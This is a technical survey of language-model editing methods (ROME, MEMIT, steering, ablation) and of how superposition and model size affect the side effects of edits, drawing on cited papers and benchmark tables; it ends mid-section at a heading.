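# Designing models whose internals remain editable as they become more capable

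## What it means to edit a model's internals

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its weights, billions of numbers that training adjusts, hold what it has learned. Sometimes part of what it has learned is wrong, out of date or dangerous. Model editing means trying to fix that part by directly changing the trained network's internals, while leaving everything else the network can do unchanged.

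The hard part of editing a model is leaving its other behavior unchanged. *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that in most networks the prediction for a single input depends on all the parameters, so a change that corrects one output can spoil others. Most research on editing still starts from models that weren't designed to be edited. A smaller line of work changes the training or the architecture, in the hope that edits to the finished model will have fewer side effects.

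### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

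A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, so the vector at "it" can include information from a noun ten words earlier. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) works on each position separately. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a typical transformer's parameters, and most methods for editing facts target them.

The usual way of reading an MLP comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. Leaving out some constants, the layer computes

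MLP(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the incoming vector and K and V are matrices of weights. The product x · Kᵀ compares x with every row of K. The function f typically sets negative results to zero, which leaves one coefficient per row. The output is the sum of the rows of V, each multiplied by its coefficient. So a row of K acts as a key that detects some pattern, and the matching row of V is the value that the layer writes into the residual stream when the pattern turns up.

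Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 key-value pairs in each layer. They sampled 160 keys, collected the 25 text fragments that activated each one most strongly, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key responded to passages about television shows, another to phrases ending in a range of times. A typical input activated between 10 and 50% of the pairs in a layer, and the layer's output combined their values. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from the top prediction of every individual value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still builds on the same formula.

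A model's weights stay fixed once training ends, while its activations are the numbers it computes anew for each input, such as the coefficients above or the contents of the residual stream.

### Four kinds of edit

An editor can rewrite a model's weights. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a common method in this literature, treats one MLP layer as a memory and inserts a new entry. As *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) describes it, the user supplies a prompt such as "Paris is located in" and a new ending like "Italy". ROME then replaces V with V + ba, where b is a column of numbers and a is a row. It chooses b and a so that the coefficients for "Paris" now produce a vector leading to "Italy", and it uses statistics about other subjects to disturb those subjects as little as possible. Some disturbance is hard to avoid, because any input whose coefficients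 overlap with b also receives a share of a. Two related methods are MEMIT, which inserts many facts at once, and MEND, which trains a second network to turn an ordinary training update into a more local one.

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. The simplest form adds a multiple of a chosen direction v to the residual stream h, giving h + αv, where α sets the strength. When the vector is no longer added, the original behaviour returns. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) took their directions from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks that break a model's activations into a few active features from a large dictionary. When they strengthened a feature for hair in a Gemma 2 model, it continued the opening "She saw" with a girl in a crowd, "her hair a mess". At a higher strength, the model repeated the word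 "hair" over and over.

Ablation deletes a component or fixes it at a constant value. Fixing the television key's coefficient at zero, for example, would stop the layer from writing that key's value. Researchers mostly use ablation to find out what depends on a component, but it is also the obvious way to remove an ability from a model.

Finally, some systems read from a store outside the original weights, and editing them means changing an entry in that store. The crudest version is a lookup table that overrides the model's output on listed inputs. Sinitsin and colleagues mention it as a common workaround that fails when an input is worded slightly differently. GRACE, a more refined editor, matches on activations rather than words.

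Prompting is none of these kinds of edit, but it has outperformed some of them in tests. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, put the new fact before the question, after the words "Imagine that". On their tests this beat ROME by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by 29 on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Prompting also leads on AxBench, a benchmark for steering, where Arad and colleagues list a score of 1.075 for it at one layer of Gemma 2 against 0.546 for their best selection of SAE features. The case for editing a model's internals anyway is that a prompt has to be there every time, takes up room in the context, and leaves the old knowledge in the weights, where another prompt can bring it out.

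General retraining, at the other extreme, updates the weights on broad data to improve the model overall, and using it to correct a single mistake requires repeating the whole run. Fine-tuning, a short further round of training, falls in between. Fine-tuning on a single fact is an imprecise editing method, and several of the comparisons below include it as a baseline.

### When an edit succeeds

John Ternus succeeded Tim Cook as Apple's chief executive on September 1, 2026, according to ABC News' *Apple's new CEO, John Ternus, takes over from Tim Cook* (2026). A model trained on older text will still name Cook as chief executive. Suppose a developer edits that model.

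| Question | Answer before | Answer after a good edit | Property tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive of Apple is … | Tim Cook | John Ternus | efficacy |
| Who runs Apple these days? | Tim Cook | John Ternus | generalization (rephrasing) |
| Where did Apple's chief executive earn a bachelor's degree? | Auburn University | University of Pennsylvania | generalization (a fact that follows) |
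| When did Tim Cook join Apple? | 1998 | 1998 | locality |
| Who was Apple's chief executive in 2015? | Tim Cook | Tim Cook | locality |

Efficacy is whether the edit produces the intended change on the edited case. Generalization is whether the change holds for other wordings and for facts that follow from it. Locality is whether everything outside the intended scope stays the same. The question about 2015 is easy to fail, because an edit that swaps one name for the other wherever Apple's chief executive comes up will also change answers about the past.

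Deciding what ought to follow takes some thought. The same announcement made Cook executive chairman and moved Arthur Levinson from chairman to lead independent director. Neither change can be derived from the bare fact that Ternus runs Apple, so each needs an edit of its own. (Facts also keep ageing. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, illustrate editing with a correction to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple", which now needs correcting itself.)

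Papers use the terms in the table inconsistently. Many write "reliability" for efficacy, as *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) does, and "specificity" for locality. A more misleading difference is that many count only rephrasings as generalization. *ALOE* (2026), which introduces an editor of that name, defines generalization as an exact match on reworded questions. Such papers classify facts that follow from the edit under "portability" or "ripple effects", if they test them at all.

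Scoring also differs between papers. Some use exact matches, while Hase and colleagues use probabilities. If the new answer had probability p before the edit and p′ after it, their rewrite score is (p′ − p) / (1 − p), the share of the possible gain that the edit achieved. Raising the probability of "Ternus" from 0.02 to 0.90 would score about 0.90. They use the same formula for rephrased prompts. To measure locality, they test a neighbouring subject. If the edit moved Paris to Italy, for example, p and p′ could be the probabilities of "Italy" for Marseille before and after the edit. The score is 1 − |p′ − p| / (0.5 + |p − 0.5|), which equals 1 if the probability did not change.

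Editing methods do worst on facts that follow from the edit. Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark of questions that combine the new fact with another one, use a different name for the subject, or test something the edit should not change. They kept only edits that had worked on the edited case and only questions the model had answered correctly beforehand. Even so, the weight-editing methods averaged between 38 and 66% across models. More recent figures are no better. *EtCon* (2025), which adds a consolidation stage after the edit, reports that its method correctly answered 26.2% of portability questions on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 24.3% on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, compared with 18.8 and 21.8% for the strongest baseline.

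### Too far and too little

An edit can spread too far, so that the model also names John Ternus as the head of Microsoft, or too little, so that the new name appears only for the exact wording the developer used. Existing methods tend to avoid one fault but not the other. In *ALOE*'s tests on the model Qwen3-8B, ROME's edits carried over to rephrased questions, but its locality fell to 0.20 or below on a scale where 1 means no change to unrelated answers. GRACE's edits hardly carried over to rephrased questions on any of the models. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found the same pattern in models that also take images, where GRACE had nearly perfect locality but almost no generalization. GRACE generalizes poorly because it retrieves a stored edit only when the new activations are very close to the ones it recorded.

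A single edit can have both faults. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures for each of three models edited with ROME, and the old answer survived unchanged in only 20 to 27% of them. In the rest, the model produced something like "unknown", or a wrong answer that differed from the old one. In extreme cases, side effects can make a model unusable. After 10,000 edits in sequence, Li and colleagues got empty strings or random characters in reply to any input.

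Locality is also the property that tests cover worst. A benchmark can check a few dozen nearby facts, but the set of facts that an edit should leave unchanged is open-ended, so a good locality score shows only that the edit did no damage to the facts tested. Cohen and colleagues concede that changing the capital of France should not affect the population of Poland, and that their benchmark does not check such distant facts.

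### Readable is not the same as editable

A part of a model whose role researchers understand is not necessarily a good place to edit. Hase and colleagues tested this for facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact with causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject's name until the model loses the answer, restores the clean activations at a few neighbouring layers, and measures how far the answer recovers. Then they edited 652 facts at various depths. At the layer where the editing method ROME is usually applied, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative, at −0.13. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised that to 94.8%. ROME scored above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation within most layers for tracing to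 predict. But they report the same pattern for other editing methods, metrics and models, so ROME's high scores probably don't fully explain the result.

Steering shows a similar split. Arad and colleagues gave each SAE feature an input score, for how well its label matches the text that activates it, and an output score, for how much strengthening it promotes the tokens in that label. A feature for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. It was easy to interpret but useless for steering, because strengthening it a lot made the model repeat "school". A hair feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Features rarely scored high on both, and discarding those with low output scores improved SAE steering two- to threefold.

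*Gradients for Interventions and Activation Values for Detection* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2026) found the same divide across 15 tasks and ten models of 70 million to 9 billion parameters. Directions computed from activations were best for detecting a concept such as gender (male or female). Directions computed from gradients, which measure how the loss would respond to a small change, were better for changing the output. They had roughly twice the effect of activation-based directions when applied in the same activation space.

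A direction may also steer well without anyone understanding it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a successful steering vector establishes only a "control handle". The vector may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut that the model's normal computation never uses, and other vectors may work equally well. They also suggest that editing facts requires more than steering does, because steering can work with just the right region of activation space, whereas changing one fact requires separating the individual elements inside that region. If they are right, a cleaner internal structure should help fact edits most.

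*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) distinguishes interpretability, which it defines as explaining why a prediction arose, from controllability, the means to change it. Even a high readability score is therefore a reason to try an edit but doesn't show that the edit will work.

### What "more capable" can mean

A model can be more capable because it has more parameters, trained on more data, or has a lower loss, which is its average error in predicting the next token. These differences usually occur together, but not always, and they may affect editing differently. For example, two models may have equal loss because one is larger and the other trained for longer.

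How a model becomes capable may affect how editable it is. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) argues that training a small model on far more data than usual keeps lowering its loss but can leave it worse after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares nine versions of a one-billion-parameter model trained with different settings, and finds that the version that did best in pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is a much broader change than an edit, so this is indirect evidence. More directly relevant, *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) finds that a model becomes steerable only partway through training, and at different stages even for concepts as close as anger and sadness.

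Training a model for structure should be judged by whether it gives better edits than the best available method applied to an ordinary model, and by what it sacrifices to do so. Ordinary models store more features than they have dimensions, which makes clean edits difficult, but developers already have them and they perform well. Training for structure may lead to a higher loss at the same size, or require labelled data or extra computation. Sinitsin and colleagues' Editable Training, for example, needs extra computation because it makes edits during training. A fair comparison would match the two models on capability, make the same edit in both, and measure efficacy, generalization and locality together. It would also have to be repeated at several sizes, because an advantage in a small model may not last in a large one.

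## Why an edit to one thing changes another

A layer recalls every fact through the same weight matrix, so changing the matrix for one fact can change the output for others. For ROME, a few lines of algebra give the exact size of that change.

### The side effect of a single edit

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and illustrated it by changing a model's location for the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris. In their notation, the second half of an MLP layer turns a vector k into an output Wk. The vector k is the list of coefficients from the previous section, and W is the transpose of V because they write vectors as columns. They call the whole list k a key, and the rest of this report does the same. Geva and colleagues used that word for a single row of the layer's first matrix.

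To make the edit, ROME first needs the key for the Space Needle, kₑ. It runs the model on the name after 50 short random openings and averages the coefficients at the name's last token. Then it searches for an output vₑ that would make the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model completes "Space Needle is a". Finally it solves for a new matrix W′ that turns kₑ into vₑ exactly and otherwise disturbs the stored facts as little as possible, measured by total squared error. The solution is

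W′ = W + (vₑ − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The vector vₑ − Wkₑ is the difference between the desired output and the current one. C is the sum of kkᵀ over the keys already stored in the layer. Nobody has a list of those keys, so ROME estimates C from Wikipedia text. The denominator is a single number that scales the change so that W′kₑ equals vₑ.

Now take some other fact with key k. Its output was Wk and is now W′k, and the difference is the side effect:

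W′k − Wk = (vₑ − Wkₑ) × (kₑᵀC⁻¹k) / (kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The fraction at the end is a single number, the overlap of k with the edited key. A fact with an overlap of 1 gets the full change towards Paris, a fact with an overlap of 0.2 gets a fifth of it, and a fact with an overlap of 0 does not change.

C⁻¹ discounts overlap in coefficients that many inputs use. Suppose a layer has only two coefficients, the first active for nearly every input and the second rarely active, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the Space Needle's key is (1, 1), a subject with the key (1, 0) gets 0.01/1.01 of the change, or about 1%, and a subject with the key (0, 1) gets about 99%. Without C, each would get half. ROME therefore barely changes the many subjects that share only the common coefficient, but it applies nearly the whole change to the few that share the rare one.

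Some overlap between keys is necessary, because an edit carries over to rephrased questions only if the subject's name produces nearly the same key in each. This kind of transformer processes text from left to right, so the key at the end of "Space Needle" can't depend on the words that follow. A sentence about the tower's height therefore uses much the same key as a sentence about its location. However wide the layer is, the new output vₑ has to carry all the other facts about the Space Needle as well, and only the penalty on "Space Needle is a" protects them.

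The formula describes the output of one layer. Later layers can shrink or amplify the change, and a small change will often not alter the model's top answer.

### What a wider layer does for random keys

Suppose that C is the identity matrix and every key is a random unit vector with d entries, where d is the number of coefficients in the layer. The overlap of two keys is then their dot product. The squared entries of a unit vector add up to 1, so its squared overlap with a random direction averages 1/d.

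If 1,000 independent edits each move the output for their own fact by one unit, the output for an unedited fact shifts slightly 1,000 times. Each shift is as likely to be negative as positive, so the shifts partly cancel. The square of the total shift is 1,000/d on average, so the typical disturbance is the square root of 1,000/d.

| Width d | Typical disturbance from one edit | After 1,000 edits | After editing 5% of the facts, with 10 facts per coefficient |
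|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.031 | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| 16,384 | 0.008 | 0.25 | 0.71 |

At the smallest width, editing moves the output for an untouched fact about as far as the output for an edited one, but in a direction that doesn't correspond to any particular answer. Making the layer 16 times as wide cuts this disturbance to a quarter.

The last column shows that the gain from width depends on holding the number of edits fixed. If a layer stores ten facts per coefficient and a developer corrects 5% of them, that takes 512 edits at the smallest width and 8,192 at the largest. The typical disturbance is 0.71 in both cases, so the extra width brings no gain. If stored facts grew in proportion to the number of weights, which rises roughly with the square of the width, the disturbance would increase with width.

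Choosing the keys carefully instead of at random would barely help. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 review by Shi, Li and colleagues, gives a lower bound on the overlap. For n unit vectors in d dimensions, with n larger than d, the squared overlaps between different vectors add up to at least n(n − d)/d, or an average of n/d − 1 per fact. With ten facts per coefficient, the best possible arrangement leaves each fact with a total squared overlap of 9, compared with about 10 for random keys, regardless of the layer's width.

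### How much real keys overlap

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the same overlap for long sequences of edits and measured it in 11 models. They chose 128 facts at random from those that all the models could complete correctly, recorded the key at the last token of each fact's subject, and computed the overlap for every pair of keys. Every layer of every model had pairs that overlapped. Most of the values were close to zero, but a few were far larger.

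Hu and colleagues summarize each layer by its kurtosis, a statistic that is high when most values are near the centre and a few are far from it. Within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, kurtosis tended to rise with model size, which they interpret as a sign of less overlap in larger models. But the Llama 2 models had lower kurtosis than smaller GPT-2 and Pythia models, so parameter count does not reliably predict kurtosis when the architecture or training data also differ.

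Kurtosis is also an indirect measure, because it describes the shape of a distribution and would stay the same if every overlap doubled. The paper's plots for the first layer of three GPT-2 models and GPT-J are better evidence. They show the values bunching more tightly around zero as the models get larger.

GPT-J, which has about 50 times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, had far fewer middling overlaps, but the largest ones stayed or grew. In the first layer, the edited key for Vladimir Mayakovsky overlapped with the key for Vladimir Bukovsky by 0.98 in GPT-2 Small and 1.00 in GPT-J. Hu and colleagues point out that changing Mayakovsky's native language to French at that layer would make Bukovsky a French speaker too. The overlap between Windows 8.1 and Mac OS X 10.1 also rose, from 0.94 or less to 1.00. GPT-J had seven pairs at 1.00, and the next highest overlap on the list was 0.13.

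Hu and colleagues take this to mean that the model treats closely related knowledge as the same, but the overlap probably arises because the names in these pairs end alike (Mayakovsky and Bukovsky, Trabaud and Rambaud, 8.1 and 10.1) and the measurement uses the last token. GPT-J runs attention alongside the MLP instead of before it, so its first MLP sees only the current token, and any two subjects with the same last token would have identical keys there. ROME usually edits middle layers, where the key also reflects the rest of the name, and the overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky may be much lower. However, Hu and colleagues found more overlap in later layers than in early ones.

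Whichever explanation is right, real keys cluster, so an average of 1/d is a poor guide to how an edit affects the neighbours it is most likely to harm. Clustering also matters over many edits. Hu and colleagues write that interference accumulates linearly, but with random keys it would grow only with the square root of the number of edits. Linear growth requires edits that keep pushing in the same direction, as they might if a developer edits many related facts. In their test, repeated ROME edits to GPT-J steadily lowered its confidence in unrelated facts until it lost them. The next section covers this kind of damage across model sizes.

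### Why models let features overlap

A space with d dimensions can contain at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than d features in that space, some of their directions must overlap, which is called superposition.

Overlap causes little error as long as few features are active at once. Shi and colleagues show this with two features that share a single number. The network stores the first as +1 and the second as −1. It reads the first as zero when the number is negative, and the second as zero when the number is positive. This fails only when both features are active, because they cancel. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the other, the expected squared error is 2 × 0.01², or 0.0002. A network that stored one feature perfectly and ignored the other would have an error of 0.01, fifty times as much.

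The trick relies on the network's processing to filter out small interference, but an edit adds a change that the network never adapted to. Shi and colleagues make the related point that changing an activation along one feature's direction also changes what the network reads along every overlapping direction.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that superposition helps explain why loss falls as models grow. They trained small networks to compress as many as 10,240 features into a much narrower layer and then reconstruct them. By adjusting weight decay, a training term that normally shrinks weights, they controlled how many features a network kept. With strong decay, a network kept about as many features as the narrow layer had dimensions and dropped the rest, so its loss depended on how common the dropped features were. When they reversed the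 term, so that it pushed each feature's weights towards a fixed length, the network kept nearly all the features in overlapping directions. Loss was then nearly proportional to 1/m, where m is the width of the narrow layer, for a wide range of feature frequencies.

The geometry of the example above explains this. When many directions are packed into m dimensions, the squared overlap between them is about 1/m, and in the crowded networks the loss comes mainly from that overlap.

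Liu and colleagues then looked at language models from four families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. In the output matrix, which turns the final vector into a score for each token, the squared overlap between tokens again fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^α, with α = 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the 1 that their theory predicts.

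Shi and colleagues caution that the comparison treats each token as one feature and measures only the output matrix, not the intermediate layers. They also note that the geometric argument assumes feature directions spread out evenly, and that in the toy networks the exponent moved away from 1 when a few features were much more common than the rest. They think the match supports a particular reading of the output matrix but doesn't identify what drives the loss in the whole network. Random directions would show the same 1/m overlap, so the overlap measurement alone is weak evidence of what training did.

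A model's vocabulary doesn't grow much as its layers get wider, so the output matrix resembles the column of the table with a fixed 1,000 edits. Whether width makes editing easier depends on whether the number of facts stored in MLP layers also stays roughly fixed or grows with the model, and this measurement doesn't show which happens.

### Interference in a trained model's weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for traces of superposition in the weights themselves. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights and a residual stream of only 256 numbers. Next they fitted a transcoder, a separate network that imitates the MLP using features that are easier to interpret. Then they multiplied out the matrices to give every direct connection between tokens, positions, features and outputs its own "virtual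 weight". There were about 331 million of these, more than 100 for each original weight.

In one example of interference, the model correctly predicts a final "E" after "ACETYLCHOLIN", but the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other connections outweigh this one, so it barely affects the output, and what effect it has is harmful. The connection exists only because thousands of tokens have to share 256 dimensions.

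Turner and colleagues ranked the virtual weights by their effect on the model's output and removed the least effective first. The model's loss was 3.38 nats. Removing 70% of the virtual weights raised it by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. So a large majority of the connections contribute very little, but the rest were still too many to read. When they kept only 1% of the virtual weights, roughly the number of weights in the original model, the model performed much worse. In a random sample, 47.6% of the virtual weights reduced the loss on average, though often by a tiny amount.

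None of this edited the transformer itself. A virtual weight is a product of the real ones, and Turner and colleagues note that no change to the original parameters is equivalent to removing a single virtual weight. To break the link between "IN" and "utions", a developer would have to change the 256 numbers that represent one of the two tokens, which would also alter that token's links to every token with an overlapping direction. ROME has the same problem, but this model is small enough to list every connection.

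### Tangled networks with room to spare

In the superposition account, the cause is a shortage of dimensions. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the cause may instead be how networks learn. Its fractured entangled representation hypothesis is that ordinary training towards a fixed objective tends to split one concept into several disconnected copies and mix those copies with unrelated functions. If so, edits would fail in both of the ways described earlier, because correcting one copy would miss the others and disturb whatever that copy is mixed with.

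Their main evidence comes from very small networks that each draw a single picture. A network receives the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, and running it on every pixel produces the image. Some of these networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking the ones they liked from a set of random mutations. One of the Picbreeder networks draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into a standard layered network, gave a copy new random weights, and trained the copy by gradient descent, the usual method, until it drew the same skull.

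The evolved network and the trained network produce skull images that look identical. To compare the networks' internals, the researchers varied one weight at a time and watched how the image changed. In the evolved network, one weight changed the height of the mouth and another made the skull wink, and the image still looked like a skull throughout. In the trained network, varying a weight warped the image in ways that didn't correspond to any particular feature. The researchers selected sweeps that show both networks at their best, describe them as broadly representative of the majority, and published the full set. They found the same contrast when they moved along random directions in weight space.

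This difference is hard to explain by capacity alone, because both networks have the same architecture. The evolved network shows that a tidy solution fits in that architecture, yet gradient descent found a messy one. If large models behave the same way, extra width would make room for a cleaner structure but would not guarantee that training uses it.

That condition is very uncertain. These are tiny networks that know one image each, and Kumar and colleagues call the setting a toy domain. They judged the sweeps by eye, with no measure of locality. The evolved skull also got its structure from an unusual history, in which people happened to select for symmetry long before anything looked like a skull. It's hard to see what the equivalent would be for a language model. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might also discover symmetry by itself, but Kumar and colleagues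 only suggest that experiment and haven't run it.

For large models, Kumar and colleagues' evidence is mostly about behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but got the same sum wrong three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. Separate mechanisms for adding different things would explain this, but so could an unreliable shared mechanism. GPT-4 no longer makes the mistake. They say this could mean that the mechanisms have merged, or only that the newer model covers more cases with the same patchwork of separate mechanisms.

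### What superposition pays for

Liu and colleagues found that, among toy networks of the same width, those with more superposition had lower loss. They recommend encouraging superposition so that smaller models can match larger ones. Hu and colleagues would prefer less superposition for editing. They derive that an edit leaves everything else untouched only if the keys don't overlap at all, and they suggest trying knowledge editing in larger models with sparser architectures. Training a model with mostly zero weights is one way to make it sparser, although researchers have done this mainly to get circuits that are easier to interpret.

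Both recommendations make sense for their own purposes, but they conflict. A layer whose keys were all perpendicular could hold only d of them. To store ten facts per coefficient without overlap, it would have to be ten times as wide. Shi and colleagues, discussing robustness to adversarial inputs, consider it unresolved whether a model of fixed capacity can reduce its overlap and still perform as well. Until someone shows that it can, a developer who trains for cleaner edits should expect to accept a higher loss or use a larger model. The exception would be any tangle of the kind that Kumar and colleagues describe, which doesn't help the model and which better training might remove without either drawback.

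## How the side effects of weight edits change with model size

If the keys in a layer were random, a fixed number of edits would do less damage in a wider model. In 2024, Li and colleagues came close to testing this. They edited six models from the Pythia family, which share their training data and range from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, with ROME and with MEMIT. The edits inserted false facts from CounterFact, a standard dataset for this purpose. After 10, 50 and 100 sequential edits, they tested the models on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on school and university subjects), BBH (difficult reasoning tasks), GSM8K (school mathematics) and CommonsenseQA.

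They conclude that ROME damages larger models more slowly, while the damage from MEMIT doesn't depend on model size. Their scores fit the claim about MEMIT better than the claim about ROME.

### Ten edits to six models

| Pythia model | MMLU before editing (%) | After 10 ROME edits | After 50 ROME edits | After 100 MEMIT edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 24.4 | 0 | 0 | 24.7 |
| 410M | 26.1 | 0 | 0 | 26.3 |
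| 1B | 25.5 | 25.5 | 0.2 | 25.5 |
| 2.8B | 28.0 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 25.6 |
| 6.9B | 25.7 | 1.9 | 0 | 25.6 |
| 12B | 26.2 | 2.6 | 0 | 25.9 |

An MMLU question has four possible answers, so guessing gives about 25%. All six models scored near that level before editing, so these scores can't show whether an edit destroyed knowledge. They mostly show whether the model still replies with one of the four letters, and a score of zero means it no longer does.

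Even on this crude measure, ROME's damage doesn't fall steadily with size. Ten edits left the 1B model's score unchanged and lowered the 2.8B model's by about five points, but the 6.9B and 12B models broke down almost as completely as the two smallest. CommonsenseQA shows the same pattern. On BBH, ten ROME edits brought every model below 1%, including the 1B model, which had scored 25% before. The claim that larger models resist ROME better rests on the results for two mid-sized models, the 1B and 2.8B.

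MEMIT barely changed the scores at any size. But a model that already scores near chance can't score much lower unless it breaks down completely, and Li and colleagues stopped this sweep at 100 edits. Their MEMIT results for the 2.8B and 6.9B models are identical to four decimal places on all four benchmarks, probably because of a copying error. If so, the sweep covers only five sizes.

The settings could explain the uneven ROME results. Users have to choose which layer ROME edits, for example, and a good choice for one model can be a bad one for another. Li and colleagues took their settings from EasyEdit, a public library of editing methods, and warn that settings can strongly affect how an edited model performs. There is some reason to suspect the settings, because parameter count alone doesn't explain why the 6.9B Pythia model broke. Llama 2 7B is about as large, yet ten ROME edits only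 lowered its MMLU score from 45.9 to 45.7%.

### Hundreds and thousands of edits

Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B start well above chance, so their decline is more informative. With ROME, Llama 2's MMLU score was 44.2% after 20 edits, 27.0% after 50 and 0.1% after 100. With MEMIT, it was still 44.3% after 100 edits but zero after 500. On Mistral, 100 MEMIT edits cut the score from 62.3% to 24.6%.

The gap between Llama 2 and Mistral, which both have about 7 billion parameters, can be much wider than that. Llama 2 scored 45.7% on MMLU after 1,000 edits with PMET, an editor related to MEMIT, but Mistral scored zero after only 20. The much smaller GPT-2 XL kept its original MMLU score after 1,000 MEMIT edits, although that score was already below chance. A size trend would have to be very strong to detect among differences this large.

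Li and colleagues measured general ability but not whether the edits worked, so an editor that changed nothing would have scored best. It is therefore hard to tell whether MEND, which left Llama 2's scores almost unchanged after 1,000 edits, had few side effects or failed to make many of the edits.

Llama 2's answers to one arithmetic question illustrate the decline. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second, and 30% fewer than that in the third, for a total of 366. The model still got this right after ten edits with either ROME or MEMIT. After 50 ROME edits it answered 9. After 50 MEMIT edits it worked out the second and third months correctly but left the first month out of the total, even though its average on GSM8K was then 15.1%, slightly better than the 14.4% it had before editing. Individual answers can therefore get worse while the average holds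 steady, though a model this weak at arithmetic might have missed this one question by chance.

Li and colleagues made 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, which left models unable to produce readable text. Most combinations of model and editor had failed long before that point, so the result can't show whether large and small models respond differently. Making the edits one at a time is also a harsh way to use MEMIT, because each edit starts from weights changed by all the earlier ones, and errors can accumulate.

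This work is all fairly old. Its newest models date from 2023, and its largest has 12 billion parameters. It establishes that several popular editors could ruin an ordinary model within a few hundred edits, but not how the number of edits a model can withstand changes with its size.

### Related facts that don't follow

An edit can leave every benchmark score intact and still be bad because it fails to update related facts that should change with it. Cohen and colleagues test for this with six kinds of question. For example, an edit might give the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe.

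| Test | What it checks after the edit |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Carminowe now has Prince as a sibling |
| Compositionality I | The profession of Prince's sibling can be Carminowe's profession |
| Compositionality II | Carminowe is a sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling |
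| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is still the same person |

Accuracy on aliases was at least 86.8% for every combination of model and method. Questions that need an extra step were much harder. On GPT-2 XL, ROME got 27% of the logical questions right and 38% of each kind of compositional question. On GPT-J, its accuracy on logical questions fell from 53.8% for randomly chosen facts to 5.5% for facts about popular subjects, perhaps because a famous person or place has many more related facts that ought to change.

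ROME did better in larger models. Its average accuracy rose from GPT-2 medium (345 million parameters) to GPT-2 large (762 million) to GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion), a fair comparison because all three belong to the same family. To test larger models, Cohen and colleagues had to switch families. On randomly chosen facts, ROME's average accuracy was 48.8% for GPT-J (6 billion), 48.7% for LLaMA (7 billion) and 58.3% for GPT-NeoX (20 billion).

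These averages mix edits that spread too little with edits that spread too far. Relation specificity measures only whether edits spread too far. On the random facts, ROME's scores were poor, at 39.4% for GPT-J, 38.9% for LLaMA and 50.7% for GPT-NeoX. The models had answered all of these questions correctly before the edit, so ROME disrupted about half or more of the other facts tested about the same subject. Such disruption would be expected, because ROME rewrites the whole output for a subject's key to change one fact. GPT-NeoX scored highest, but it is a single model from a different family.

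The test questions also differed between models, because each model was tested only on questions it could answer before editing. For recent facts, that was 29% of the questions for GPT-2 XL and 45% for GPT-NeoX, so the larger model's test included questions that the smaller one couldn't answer. If obscure facts are harder to edit consistently, the comparison understates the advantage of size. But the logical questions were harder for popular subjects, which suggests that it may overstate the advantage instead. A cleaner comparison would score every model only on the questions that all of them can answer.

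### Facts implanted by training on documents

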